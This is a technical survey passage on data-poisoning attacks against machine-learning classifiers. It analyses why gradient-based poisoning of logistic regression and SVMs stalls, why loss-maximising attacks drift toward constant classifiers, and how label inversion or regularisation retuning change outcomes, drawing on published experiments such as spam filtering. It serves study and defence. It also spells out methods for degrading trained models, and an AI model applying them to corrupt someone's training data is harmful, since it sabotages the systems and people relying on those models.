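For logistic regression, Costa and colleagues rewrite the problem so that the attacker's objective is concave and the learner's condition for a minimum is linear in new variables. All the non-convexity is then in equations that set one variable equal to the product of two others. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, also note that the two-level problem is generally non-convex even if the learner's problem is convex, so gradient methods may return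 suboptimal attacks. Mei and Zhu described the cost function in their attack as convex, but Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) report in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that Mei and Zhu later told them this was incorrect.

### When the hypergradient vanishes

The hypergradient is the product $-M^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$, and the ascent loses its direction if any of the three factors vanishes.

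The slope of the validation loss in the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, is zero when the model already fits the validation data as well as it can. In the one-weight example, this happens at $x = 0$ and $x = -1$. If the validation loss is convex, the slope is zero only where the loss is as low as possible. This is the worst result for the attacker, and an ascent that starts exactly there never moves. With the hinge loss, the slope can be zero over a whole region, because only validation points with a loss above zero contribute to it. If every validation email has a margin above 1, the slope is exactly zero and the attack cannot start. The logistic loss has no flat region, but an email with a margin of 10 contributes a slope of only about 0.00005.

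$H^{-1}$ shrinks as the training loss becomes more steeply curved, though it does not reach zero. In the one-weight example, the Hessian grows from 210 at $x = 1$ to 100,200 at $x = -100$, which slows the run to the left. A stronger penalty on large weights has the same effect, and Demontis and colleagues note that the poisoning gradient for support vector machines is larger when the model is weakly regularised.

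The hinge loss causes a different problem with the Hessian. It consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the penalty supplies all the curvature. The formula then has no information about how the clean points would resist a change in the weights. Koh and colleagues found that the resulting gradient is a very poor guide to where the poison points should move, and that the attack easily gets stuck. They compute the gradient from a smoothed version instead,

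$$\delta \log\left(1 + e^{(1-m)/\delta}\right),$$

where $m$ is the margin and $\delta$ is a small positive number. As $\delta$ shrinks, this approaches the hinge loss. At a margin of 1.2 the hinge loss has no slope, while the smoothed loss with $\delta = 0.1$ has a slope of −0.12, so the attacker can see an effect before the point crosses the corner.

$M$, the change in the learner's gradient when a poison point moves slightly, is zero at both local maxima of the one-weight example. In that example, $M = 20wx + 10$, which is zero when the model predicts −0.5 at the poison points. $M$ is also zero when the poison point has no effect on the learner.

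Support vector machines often ignore points in this way. In the linear case, the learned weights are a sum of training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and a fixed maximum. The support vectors are the examples with positive $\alpha$, and they lie on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. Examples on the right side and outside the margin have $\alpha = 0$. Biggio and colleagues call these reserve points, and removing one leaves the model unchanged. A poison point's hypergradient is proportional to its $\alpha$, so it is exactly zero when the point becomes a reserve point.

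With two clean points on a line, one at 1 labeled $+1$ and one at −1 labeled $-1$, the boundary lies at 0. A poison point at 3 labeled $+1$ is a reserve point, so moving it anywhere above 1 doesn't shift the boundary. Moving it to 0.5 would make it a support vector and shift the boundary to −0.25. The gradient at 3 is zero, so an attacker who starts there can't tell from it that moving the point left past 1 would help.

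In the experiments of Biggio and colleagues on handwritten digits, gradient ascent made the poison points look more like the class on their label. For example, an image of a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually took on the straight lower stroke of a 1. The more a poison point resembles its labelled class, the more likely it is to end up far enough on that class's side to have no effect.

With many weights, the product can also be zero when none of its factors is. This happens if every change in the weights that a poison point can cause is perpendicular to the gradient of the validation loss.

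### How well the evidence supports "stuck in a local maximum"

The most direct evidence comes from Biggio and colleagues, who mapped the loss and error for a single poison point and traced the path of gradient ascent on the maps. They did this for two versions of the support vector machine. In the version with a straight decision boundary, the point moved to a corner of the permitted square, which ran from −4 to 4 in both directions. The loss has no upper limit in this case, so the ascent stopped only because it reached the edge of the square, and a larger square would have allowed more damage.

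The other version used a radial basis function kernel, which allows curved boundaries and makes each training point's influence fade with distance. With these settings, that influence is 0.78 at a distance of 1 and 0.002 at a distance of 5. A poison point far from the data therefore has little effect on predictions for that data, and the path ended at a local maximum inside the square, which also had the highest classification error on the map.

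These maps show that the ascent missed little in these runs, but they cover only one poison point with two features, and the ascent ran from one start for each classifier. Nobody can make such a map for real data. With 100 positions per feature, mapping two features takes 10,000 training runs, and mapping a digit with 784 pixels would take $10^{1568}$.

Later papers are more pessimistic, but they mostly infer the cause rather than test it. Steinhardt and colleagues compared gradient ascent with their own min-max attack on image data from which a defender had removed outliers. Gradient ascent did clearly worse, and they wrote that it "seems to get stuck in local minima". The gap is well measured, because their own attack raised the training loss almost to a proven upper limit, but they did not test what had stopped gradient ascent. There was also little to gain in this setting, since no attack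 they tried raised the classification error above 4%, even with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

Koh and colleagues found a larger gap when they attacked a classifier of the digits 1 and 7 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Their gradient attack raised the test error by 7.5 percentage points, while an earlier specialised method by Steinhardt and colleagues had raised it by 39. Koh and colleagues say that poor tuning of the step size, a poor starting point or a weakness of gradient methods could explain the difference.

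Their experiment also suggests that the permitted range was part of the problem. The defender removes points that lie too far from the average of their class, so the attacker has to stay within that limit. When the attacker calculated the limit once from the clean data, the attack stopped at that limit and the error rose by only 1.1 points. When the attacker recalculated the limit as the poison points shifted the averages, the attack could go further and the error rose by 7.5 points.

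Other defences can trap gradient ascent in a similar way. If the defender removes points with a high loss, and the attacker keeps each poison point's loss low under the current model, those points can barely change the model. The next round then starts from almost the same model, so the attacker faces almost the same limit.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) state in the introduction to *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* that gradient attacks often get stuck in bad local optima. They cite Steinhardt and colleagues and Koh and colleagues for this, so the statement adds no independent evidence. Their appendix contains a new comparison on the same two digits, with 13,007 clean training images. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues lowered the test accuracy of a support vector machine from 98.9% to 96.8%. The attack of Suya and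 colleagues, which steers training towards a bad model chosen in advance, lowered it to 84.3%. For logistic regression, test accuracy was 95.7% under the gradient attack of Demontis and colleagues and 83.1% under the attack of Suya and colleagues.

The gradient attacks had some disadvantages in this comparison. They were so slow that Suya and colleagues added each optimised point 100 times for the support vector machine and 10 times for logistic regression. The 3,900 poison points for the support vector machine therefore had only about 39 distinct positions, and the run still took three days. For logistic regression, using 10 copies of each point reduced the damage by at most 0.3 percentage points at lower poisoning fractions, but checking the effect of using 100 copies was infeasible. The attacker also used only 70% of the training data to craft the points and kept the rest for validation.

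These handicaps probably don't account for a gap of more than 12 points. Gradient ascent clearly fell short of what was possible in this test. But the comparison measures only final accuracy, which doesn't show whether the poisoning points had reached a local maximum, an edge or a plateau. Cinà and colleagues are similarly general, listing the shape of the loss surface as one of several factors that weaken gradient-based poisoning.

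### Better starting points and more of them

Gradient attacks usually start from a copy of a clean training point with its label flipped. According to *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), all earlier gradient attacks began this way. The one-weight example shows why this works. The poison points are labelled −1, so a mislabelled copy of the clean point $(1, 1)$ starts at $x = 1$, and the ascent from there leads to 40.5. A correctly labelled copy of $(-1, -1)$ starts at $x = -1$, where the hypergradient is exactly zero.

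In a support vector machine, a mislabelled copy usually lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so it starts with a large coefficient. Biggio and colleagues advise starting well inside the margin of the class the point is labelled as, because a point near that margin's edge may become a reserve point and stop moving. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) repeats the advice, and *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) warns that an attack from a correctly classified point will probably not start. These warnings follow from the formula, so they need less experimental support than a claim about local maxima.

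Flipping labels has no direct equivalent in regression, where the model predicts a number. *Manipulating Machine Learning* imitates it by changing the target values of the copied points. Its attack can also adjust these values together with the features. Starting from a mislabelled copy avoids the dead regions around well-fitted points but doesn't guarantee a good maximum. Biggio and colleagues left open which clean points make the best starting set.

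The standard remedy for local maxima is to run the attack from several random starts and keep the best result. If $x$ lies between −10 and 10 in the one-weight example, half of all starts lead to the best attack, so five random starts have a 97% chance of finding it. Restarts can't raise the error in this example, because no position in that range causes any error.

Restarts take a lot of computation in poisoning. One start takes about 2,000 training runs for a single poison point, so ten starts take about 20,000. Demontis and colleagues recommend several starts for evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a trained model. Another start adds little computation in that setting because the model isn't retrained. Their advice is plausible for poisoning too, but they don't test it there.

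### Moving points one at a time or together

With more poison points, it is more likely that at least one starts badly, but the points affect one another, and those that start well can help the others. Suppose the attacker can move the five poison points of the one-weight example separately. If all five start at −0.3, they go to the poor maximum at −0.49. If four start at 1 and one at −0.3, the four have already pushed the weight below 1, and the hypergradient moves the fifth to the right, away from the poor maximum. Treating the points as independent therefore overstates the problem. Under that assumption, if each of 20 points had a 50% chance of a good start, all of them would start well about once in a million attempts.

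Attackers commonly move one poison point at a time. The attack in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) optimises each new point with all the earlier ones already in the training set. It maximises the loss on clean and poisoned points together, so part of the increase in loss may come from the poison points themselves.

An attack that moves one point at a time can stop where moving points together would still raise the loss. Suppose two points with positions $a$ and $b$ raise the loss by $4ab - a^2 - b^2$. At $a = b = 0$, moving either point alone by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01, while moving both by 0.1 raises it by 0.02. The joint gradient is also zero there, so the attacker would need a small random push to get away. From almost any nearby position, following the joint gradient raises the loss.

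Carnerero-Cano and colleagues update all the poison points in the same step. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* does the same to save computation, since one trained model then gives the hypergradients for every point.

Koh and colleagues reduce the number of positions instead. They prove that, for a support vector machine or logistic regression with two classes, two distinct poison points, one per class, can produce any model that a larger set could. The proof assumes that each point can be copied a fractional number of times and that the permitted region for each class is convex. On the Enron emails with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, this replaces about 124 separately optimised points with two, and about 630,000 adjustable features with about 10,000. The best attack is still available, but gradient ascent may miss it, since even the one-weight example, with a single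 adjustable number, has a poor local maximum.

The Enron experiment suggests that such changes matter, though it doesn't separate their effects. With two shared points, the smoothed hinge loss and a better way of rounding word counts to whole numbers, the attack raised the test error from 3% to 21%, compared with at most 10% when it used none of the three. The rounding accounts for a few percentage points of the difference. The rest could come from a better search, but also from evading the defender, because separately optimised points end up far apart and some anomaly detectors remove isolated ones.

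## Why maximising the loss favours constant classifiers

In the one-weight example, one run of the ascent headed towards a model that predicts almost zero for every input, and attacks on classifiers can likewise end at a constant classifier. With two equally common classes, a constant classifier is wrong half the time, while an inverted classifier, which separates the classes but swaps their labels, is always wrong. The constant classifier can still have the higher loss, in which case an attacker who maximises loss will choose it even though it causes fewer errors.

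### Confident errors on one class

Suppose half the clean points lie at $x = 1$ with label $+1$, and the other half at $x = -1$ with label $-1$. Logistic regression gives each point the score $wx + b$, where the intercept $b$ is a number added to every score, and the sign of the score is the verdict. The positives then have a margin of $w + b$ and the negatives a margin of $w - b$, so the average loss is

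$$L(w, b) = \tfrac12 \log\left(1 + e^{-(w+b)}\right) + \tfrac12 \log\left(1 + e^{-(w-b)}\right).$$

| Classifier | $w$ | $b$ | Margin of positives | Margin of negatives | Loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0% |
| Constant | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 2.02 | 50% |
| Inverted | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1.31 | 100% |

The constant classifier has almost no loss on the positives, but its loss on each negative is 4.02 because it misclassifies the negatives with high confidence. The inverted classifier misclassifies every example, but with low confidence.

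Which classifier has the higher loss depends on how far the attacker can move $w$ and $b$. With $b = 0$ and $w = -4$, the inverted classifier has a loss of 4.02, twice that of the constant one. A constant classifier has a higher loss than the inverted one in the table only if $b$ is above 2.46. For large values, the constant classifier's loss grows like $b/2$ and the inverted classifier's like $|w|$, so the attacker has to move $b$ about twice as far as $w$ to reach the same loss.

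The constant classifier is not a local maximum here. At $w = 0$, the slope of the loss in $w$ is $-\tfrac12$ for every $b$, so lowering $w$ by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.05. At $b = 4$, the slope in $b$ is 0.48. An attacker who could set the weights directly could therefore raise the loss almost equally fast by lowering $w$ or raising $b$, but only lowering $w$ leads to the inverted classifier.

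Gradient ascent on $w$ and $b$ together doesn't raise the error above 50% in any reasonable time. A point's contribution to the gradient is close to 1 if the classifier is confidently wrong about it and close to 0 if the classifier is confidently right, so the ascent mostly increases the loss on points that are already misclassified. Starting from $w = 0$ and $b = 4$, it drives the negatives' margin from −4 to about −62 before the positives' margin falls to zero. Meanwhile, the loss rises and the error stays at 50%.

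A real attacker can't set the weights, and training steers them away from such extreme values because these would make the loss on the clean training points huge too. How strongly it does so depends on the kind of model.

### When a constant classifier is stationary

The slope in $w$ would vanish if the feature that $w$ multiplies stopped depending on the input. This can't happen in logistic regression, where the features are fixed, but it can in a neural network, which computes its own features. For example, a network with one hidden unit, $h = \max(0, ux + a)$, can compute the score $vh + b$. The unit is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs zero whenever $ux + a$ is negative. With $u = 1$ and $a = -3$, $ux + a$ is −2 for the positives and −4 for the negatives, so $h = 0$ for both and every input gets the score $b$.

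Small changes to $u$ or $a$ leave $h$ at zero, and $v$ is multiplied by $h$, so none of the three affects the loss. Only $b$ does, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ is zero when the predicted probability of a positive equals the share of positives. With balanced classes, this happens at $b = 0$, where the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The network is then a constant classifier, and the gradient of the loss is zero.

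Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, prove the general version for ReLU networks trained on squared error. If the network's output is constant and equal to the average target, the gradient is zero in every weight and intercept. They also trained networks with ten layers, two units wide, to fit the function $|x|$, which a two-layer network of that width can represent exactly. About 90% collapsed to the average value, whichever standard optimiser they used.

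The networks in that experiment were unusually narrow. For a given input, the formula of Lu, Karniadakis and Su puts the chance of a dead layer somewhere among nine hidden layers at

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-N}\right)^9$$

at the start of training, where $N$ is the number of units per layer. This is 92% for two units and about two in a billion for 32, so networks of ordinary width rarely start out dead.

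When the network collapses, the attacker's objective reaches a plateau. If the poison points also produce $h = 0$, moving them slightly does not affect training, so the factor $M$ in the hypergradient is zero. The hypergradient then vanishes even if the poison points have shifted the class frequencies and $b$ no longer matches the validation data.

Networks that train normally also give nearly constant output early in training. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear networks with several layers and intercepts first learn the best output that ignores the input, which for squared error is the average target. It also reports the same early phase in convolutional networks trained on digits and photographs. The networks then learn to separate the inputs, so a constant classifier early in training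 is not a sign of a trap. However, it could mislead an attacker who estimates the hypergradient from a shortened training run, since the model may still be in this phase.

An attacker can also try to cause the collapse. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, build a copy of the network whose weights tend to silence its ReLU units. They create images whose training gradients at that copy match chosen reference gradients, and add them to the training set of a fresh network. With 200 such images among 60,000 handwritten digits, test accuracy after five passes through the data was 86–88% in most conditions, compared with about 96% without poison. A constant classifier would score about 10% on ten digits, so the poisoned networks were still far from constant. Each condition was run only once, and in some of them accuracy recovered before the fifth pass ended.

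### A ceiling on the loss

The learner can always fall back on the uniform prediction, which gives each of $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. Its loss is $\log K$ on every point, clean or poisoned, so its total over $n$ clean points and $\varepsilon n$ poison points is $(1 + \varepsilon)\,n \log K$. A learner that minimises its training loss does at least as well as this. The poison points' share of the total can't be negative, and neither can a penalty on large weights, which is zero for the uniform prediction. The clean points therefore have a total loss of at most $(1+\varepsilon)\,n\log K$, and

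$$\text{average loss on clean training data} \;\le\; (1 + \varepsilon) \log K .$$

With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the ceiling on the loss is 0.728. This rules out the constant classifier with $b = 4$ and the inverted one with $w = -1$. In the example, the constant classifier with $b = 0.53$ and the inverted classifier with $w = -0.068$ both have a loss of 0.728. The first misclassifies 50% of the points and the second 100%, but an attacker who looks only at the loss has no reason to prefer either.

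In a two-class problem, a misclassified point has a loss of at least $\log 2$. The ceiling on the average loss is slightly more than $\log 2$, so the learner could misclassify every point, but only if it is barely wrong on each. Confident errors on one class produce the same total loss with fewer mistakes.

The poison points may not be able to reach the ceiling. Suppose the example has 100 clean points in each class and ten poison points, with no penalty on the weights. At $w = 0$ the clean points oppose a rise in the intercept $b$ with a slope of $100\tanh(b/2)$, while each poison point can push $b$ up with a slope of at most 1. So $b$ can't exceed 0.20, where the loss is 0.698. If the poison points can lie anywhere, placing five at about $x = 46$ with label $-1$ and five at the mirrored position with label $+1$ gives $w = -0.027$ and $b = 0$, an inverted classifier with a loss of 0.707.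 If features must lie between −10 and 10, the same arrangement leaves $w$ at 0.21, and the classifier makes no errors.

The ceiling also does not directly limit validation loss, which most attackers maximise. A large network can fit all its training points, clean and poisoned, with almost no training loss. If it then misclassifies one validation point in ten with a margin of −19, its validation loss is at least 1.9, far above the ceiling. The ceiling therefore does not constrain attacks on such networks. It matters most for simple models trained on many points, whose training and validation losses are close, and it applies exactly when the attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data.

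### Between the correct and the inverted classifier

In the example, the classifier gives every point the same label whenever $|w|$ is smaller than $|b|$. An attack that lowers $w$ from a positive value must therefore pass through a range of constant classifiers before it reaches an inverted one. With balanced classes, $b$ can be zero and the range has no width, but most real data sets are unbalanced.

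Suppose 39% of the clean points are positive, which is the share of spam in a common collection of emails, and the poison points lower $w$ while the intercept keeps following the clean class frequencies. At $w = 0$ the intercept is $\log(0.39/0.61)$, or −0.447. As $w$ falls from 0.38 to −0.64, the classifier labels every point negative, so the error stays at 39% while the loss doubles from 0.51 to 1.02.

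Even with 20% poison points the ceiling is only 0.832, so this attack cannot invert the classifier. To get further, the attacker would also have to move the intercept closer to zero, for example by labelling more poison points positive. An attacker who maximises the loss has no particular reason to move the intercept, because the loss rises throughout the attack.

### Attacks on eight data sets

Costa and colleagues attacked logistic regression in a setting where the ceiling applies exactly, because their attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker put poison points anywhere in that range. The poison labels alternated between the two classes, so the attacker could not give every poison point the same label. They trained on 30% of each data set and tested on the rest, using five random splits. For each split, they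 ran a local optimiser from five random starts and kept the attack with the highest loss.

They measured accuracy and also the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. If $p$ is the share of test points that are truly positive, $q$ the share that the classifier calls positive, and $s$ the share that are both, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{s - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} .$$

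A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and one that gets every label wrong has an MCC of −1. For a constant classifier, the numerator and denominator of the MCC formula are both zero, so its MCC is set to 0 by convention. Suppose 39 of 100 emails are spam, and a filter catches 33 of them and wrongly flags 5 legitimate emails. Its accuracy is 89% and its MCC is 0.77. A filter that lets everything through still has an accuracy of 61%, but its MCC is 0.

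The table gives the average losses in accuracy and MCC at two poisoning fractions.

| Data set | Share of larger class | Accuracy lost, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Accuracy lost, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | MCC lost, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 65% | 0.014 | 0.099 | 0.212 |
| Stock market direction | 52% | 0.012 | 0.003 | −0.025 |
| Glass fragments | 68% | 0.015 | 0.171 | 0.692 |
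| Universities (College) | 73% | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.774 |
| Orange juice brands | 61% | 0.035 | 0.093 | 0.210 |
| Banknotes | 56% | 0.132 | 0.287 | 0.596 |
| Radar signals | 64% | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.276 |
| Emails (Spambase) | 61% | 0.260 | 0.267 | 0.769 |

The stock market results are weak evidence about the effect of poisoning, because the clean model was right only 51% of the time and there was almost no accuracy to lose. The banknote classifier lost the most accuracy, and its accuracy kept falling as the attacker added more points. On Spambase, nearly all the damage had occurred by $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and three further increases in the number of poison points added less than one percentage point.

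Costa and colleagues report that the MCC came close to zero on Spambase from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and on College from $\varepsilon = 0.15$. They do not describe the poisoned models as constant, but the figures suggest that they were. Random predictions could also give an MCC near zero, but on Spambase they would push accuracy below 61%, and lower still the more often the filter labelled emails as spam. If the poisoned filter instead labels every email legitimate, an accuracy loss of 0.267 implies a clean accuracy of about 88%, roughly what a clean MCC of 0.77 would suggest. The same calculation for College gives a clean accuracy of about 91.5%.

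The losses support this reading, with one qualification. Spambase had 1,380 clean training emails, and the attack's average total loss at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ was about 908, or 0.658 per email. The best constant prediction, a 39% chance of spam for every email, has a loss of

$$-0.39\log 0.39 - 0.61\log 0.61 \approx 0.669$$

per email, or 923 in total. The poisoned model was therefore only slightly better than one that ignores the email altogether.

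At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the total loss was about 998, or 0.723 per email, which is more than a constant prediction could have produced. Logistic regression with an intercept makes its predicted probabilities add up to the number of training points labelled positive, apart from a small effect of the penalty. That number is about 676 here, made up of about 538 spam emails and 138 poison points. The 276 poison points can contribute anything between 0 and 276 to this sum, so the average prediction for a clean email lies between 0.29 and 0.49. Predicting the same probability in that range for every clean email would give a total loss of at most 955. The model's probabilities must therefore have varied between emails in a way that was useless or misleading, even if nearly all of them gave the same classification.

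This fits the one-feature example, in which the loss keeps rising while the error stays constant. Costa and colleagues warn that a plateau in accuracy doesn't imply one in the attacker's objective, because probabilities can change without changing any predicted class. An attacker who continued past $\varepsilon = 0.05$, where accuracy had levelled off, would have increased the loss by a further 10% but caused almost no extra errors.

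On College, the predicted classes became nearly constant before the probabilities did. With 234 training points and 73% in the larger class, the best constant prediction has a total loss of about 137. In separate, longer searches on one split, the attack reached a loss of 102 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 128 at 0.15 and 137 at 0.2. At 0.15 the average MCC was close to zero, but a loss of 128 means that the probabilities still carried some information about the labels. With so many points in one class, moderately weakening the weights is enough to put almost every predicted probability on the same side of 0.5.

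These were local searches, so a better attack may exist on either data set. The known global bounds for logistic regression are too loose to rule one out. The alternating labels limited the attacker's control over the intercept, which may also have made constant classifiers more likely.

### Learners that retune their regularisation

The experiments on the eight data sets kept the strength of the penalty on large weights fixed. In practice, people usually choose it using validation data. If those data are clean but the training data are poisoned, this can lead to a stronger penalty, which shrinks the weights.

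Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed including this choice in the attacker's problem. The learner's penalty is $\tfrac12 e^{\lambda}\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and the outer problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val}, \theta^*) .$$

The attacker moves the poison points up the hypergradient while the learner moves the penalty strength $\lambda$ down its own hypergradient. One small example used a classifier trained on 16 points per class plus one poison point. That point could turn the decision boundary considerably without a penalty, but barely moved it with a strong one. When $\lambda$ was chosen on clean validation data, it was highest for the poison positions that would otherwise have done the most damage.

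The same thing happens on real images. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, attacked logistic regression on pairs of digits, clothes and animals. As the poisoning fraction rose, the learner chose a larger $\lambda$ and its weights shrank. The test error rose far less than with a fixed penalty chosen on clean data, and beyond some point more poison did not increase the error. A very strong fixed penalty gave similar protection but made the model clearly worse when there was no attack.

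*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) extends the test to networks with two hidden layers. It uses 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted validation images, and the attacker replaces up to 35% of the training images. For logistic regression, the chosen $\lambda$ rises with the poisoning fraction and then levels off. Without a penalty, poisoning makes the weights larger. The penalty protects the networks more than it protects logistic regression. When each layer has its own $\lambda$, the values for the later layers rise fastest at first.

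With retuning, the upper bound also holds for the validation loss. If the penalty covers the intercept, a large enough $\lambda$ brings all the weights close to zero and the validation loss close to $\log K$, whatever the poison points are. A learner that picks the best $\lambda$ on the attacker's validation set can therefore keep the loss there at or below $\log K$, which is 0.693 for two classes. If the loss levels off near this value during an attack, the cause may be the learner's retuning rather than a local maximum of the original problem.

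Smaller weights don't make a classifier constant by themselves, since halving both $w$ and $b$ halves every score but changes no prediction. The predictions become constant only if the weights shrink much more than the intercept does. In these experiments the test error rose only moderately, so the learners had mostly become less confident while still separating the classes. The defence also depends on clean validation data, because ordinary cross-validation takes its validation points from the training set and would tune $\lambda$ on poisoned data.

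### Whether a constant classifier counts as success

A constant classifier would be good enough for many attackers. With $K$ equally common classes, its error is $1 - 1/K$, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. An inverted classifier would therefore add little with ten or more classes. A constant classifier also destroys information that an inverted one preserves. An owner who notices that a two-class filter is inverted can fix it by swapping its two answers, but would have to retrain a constant filter.

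The case for constant classifiers is weaker when there are two unbalanced classes. A filter that labels every email "legitimate" misclassifies 39% of the Spambase emails, and the equivalent model for College misclassifies only 27% of the universities. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a test that always returns "healthy" has an error of 1%. The test is useless, but it does hardly any harm by the error measure that defines an indiscriminate attack.

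Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, make the constant classifier the explicit goal. Their attacker picks a "supplanter class" and tries to make the model assign all new images to it. Their example is a military system that classifies every bird and plane as a missile. They measure success by how much the attack increases the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the supplanter class. Unlike overall accuracy, this measure shows whether the errors all go to the chosen class. They also describe the opposite attack, which reduces the model's performance on one "victim class" without affecting the others.

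Zhao and Lao found that adding ordinary images mislabelled as the supplanter class was not enough to make a network constant, since it neither lowered accuracy much nor drew the other classes towards the supplanter. They avoided the hypergradient because it is hard to compute for deep networks. Instead, they take an image from another class, alter it so that the existing model's score for its true class rises and its score for the supplanter class falls, and label it as the supplanter class. To fit such an image, the network has to extend the supplanter class deep into the region of another class. They report that this works on networks of several sizes that start from pre-trained weights and continue training on the poisoned data.

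At least one attack produces a constant classifier deliberately, but one can also arise as a by-product of maximising the loss. To cause more errors than a constant classifier makes, an attacker needs an objective that does not reward increasing the model's confidence in errors it already makes. Inverting the labels is one way to get such an objective.

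## Inverted labels and other changes to the attacker's loss

In label inversion, the attacker swaps the labels of a two-class validation set, so that spam counts as legitimate and legitimate mail as spam. The attacker then looks for poison points that minimise the trained model's loss on the swapped labels. An email with margin $m$ contributes $\log(1+e^{m})$ to this inverted loss, compared with $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to the usual validation loss, which the attacker would otherwise maximise.

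Both objectives improve for the attacker as margins fall, but they are sensitive to different emails. When the filter classifies an email correctly with a margin of 10, a small fall in the margin changes the usual loss at a rate of 0.00005 and the inverted loss at a rate of 0.99995. At a margin of −10, the two rates are swapped. With inverted labels, the attacker therefore gains most by lowering the margins of emails that the filter still classifies correctly, and almost nothing by further lowering margins that are already very negative.

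Inverting the labels corrects the ranking in the logistic example, where half the points lie at $x = 1$ and half at $x = -1$. The constant classifier with $b = 4$ still has a loss of 2.02, because it is as wrong about one class as before, but a high loss is now bad for the attacker. The inverted classifier with $w = -1$ has a loss of 0.31. Inversion also breaks the tie at the ceiling on the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the constant classifier with $b = 0.53$ and the inverted one with $w = -0.068$ both had a loss of 0.728 on the original labels. On the swapped labels, the constant classifier's loss is still 0.728, while the inverted one's falls to 0.660.

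### One minimum in place of several maxima

The logistic loss is convex in the model's weights, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Its maximum over a limited range lies at the edge, where there may be several local maxima. Suppose the attacker in the logistic example could choose any $w$ between −1 and 1 and any $b$ between −4 and 4. The loss on the true labels then has two local maxima, both at $w = -1$, one with $b = 4$ and the other with $b = -4$. Both are constant classifiers with a loss of 2.53, and gradient ascent ends at one of them unless it starts at exactly $b = 0$. The inverted loss has a single minimum, the inverted classifier at $w = -1$ and $b = 0$, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

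When the classes are unbalanced, inversion also gives the attacker a reason to move the intercept $b$. If 39% of emails are spam and the filter doesn't use their content, $b$ is −0.447 and the filter labels every email legitimate. The usual validation loss is flat in $b$ at that point, but the inverted loss falls at a rate of 0.22 as $b$ rises. Once $b$ passes zero, the filter flags every email as spam, and the error rises from 39% to 61%.

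A low inverted loss also guarantees a certain number of errors. Every correctly classified email contributes at least $\log 2$ to it, so

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{L_{inv}}{\log 2},$$

where $L_{inv}$ is the average inverted loss. A score of 0.31 guarantees an error of at least 55%. A high loss on the true labels gives no comparable guarantee, since it may come from a single email.

For logistic regression, this guarantee is always weak on the clean training data. A point's usual and inverted losses add up to at least $2\log 2$, and the average usual loss can't exceed $(1+\varepsilon)\log 2$. The average inverted loss is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log 2$, so the guaranteed error is at most $\varepsilon$. An attacker with 5% poison points may cause an error rate far above 5%, but can't prove it from the inverted loss.

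Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, use the same formula for test-time attacks, which alter an input to a trained model. They observe that an attacker who maximises the usual loss is maximising an upper bound on the error, when a lower bound would be more appropriate. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that gradient steps on the new loss find a nearly optimal change to the input if a strong enough one exists. The proof doesn't extend to poisoning, where the model changes after every step.

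### The attack on online learners

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) introduced the term "label inversion" in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. Their learner is a linear classifier that receives training examples one at a time and updates its weights after each. The attacker knows the whole stream in advance and can change a limited number of examples, but must keep every feature between −1 and 1. In the semi-online version, the attacker wants the final model to perform badly. In the fully online version, which fits a tool that forecasts prices while it learns, the attacker wants the models to perform badly throughout the stream.

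They replaced the classification error with the logistic loss on validation data, which is differentiable, and then stated without derivation that this loss "still has local maxima at the constant classifier". This can't be true in the interior of the range of weights, because a function that curves upwards has no peak there, but it can be true at the edges, as in the example with two constant classifiers. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, describe label inversion more broadly, as a way to cope with multiple local maxima. That is accurate for maxima over the model's weights but overstates how much label inversion helps with maxima over the poison points.

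Wang and Chaudhuri tested the method on four two-class problems: two synthetic clouds of points, the digits 1 and 7, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam. Each stream had 400 examples, the attacker had 200 validation examples, and the learner was more than 90% accurate on clean data. They averaged the results over eight runs and compared three ways of choosing which examples to change:

- The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example has the largest gradient.
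- The interval attack alters a consecutive run of examples and tries many positions for the run.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a block at the start and then further examples at regular intervals.

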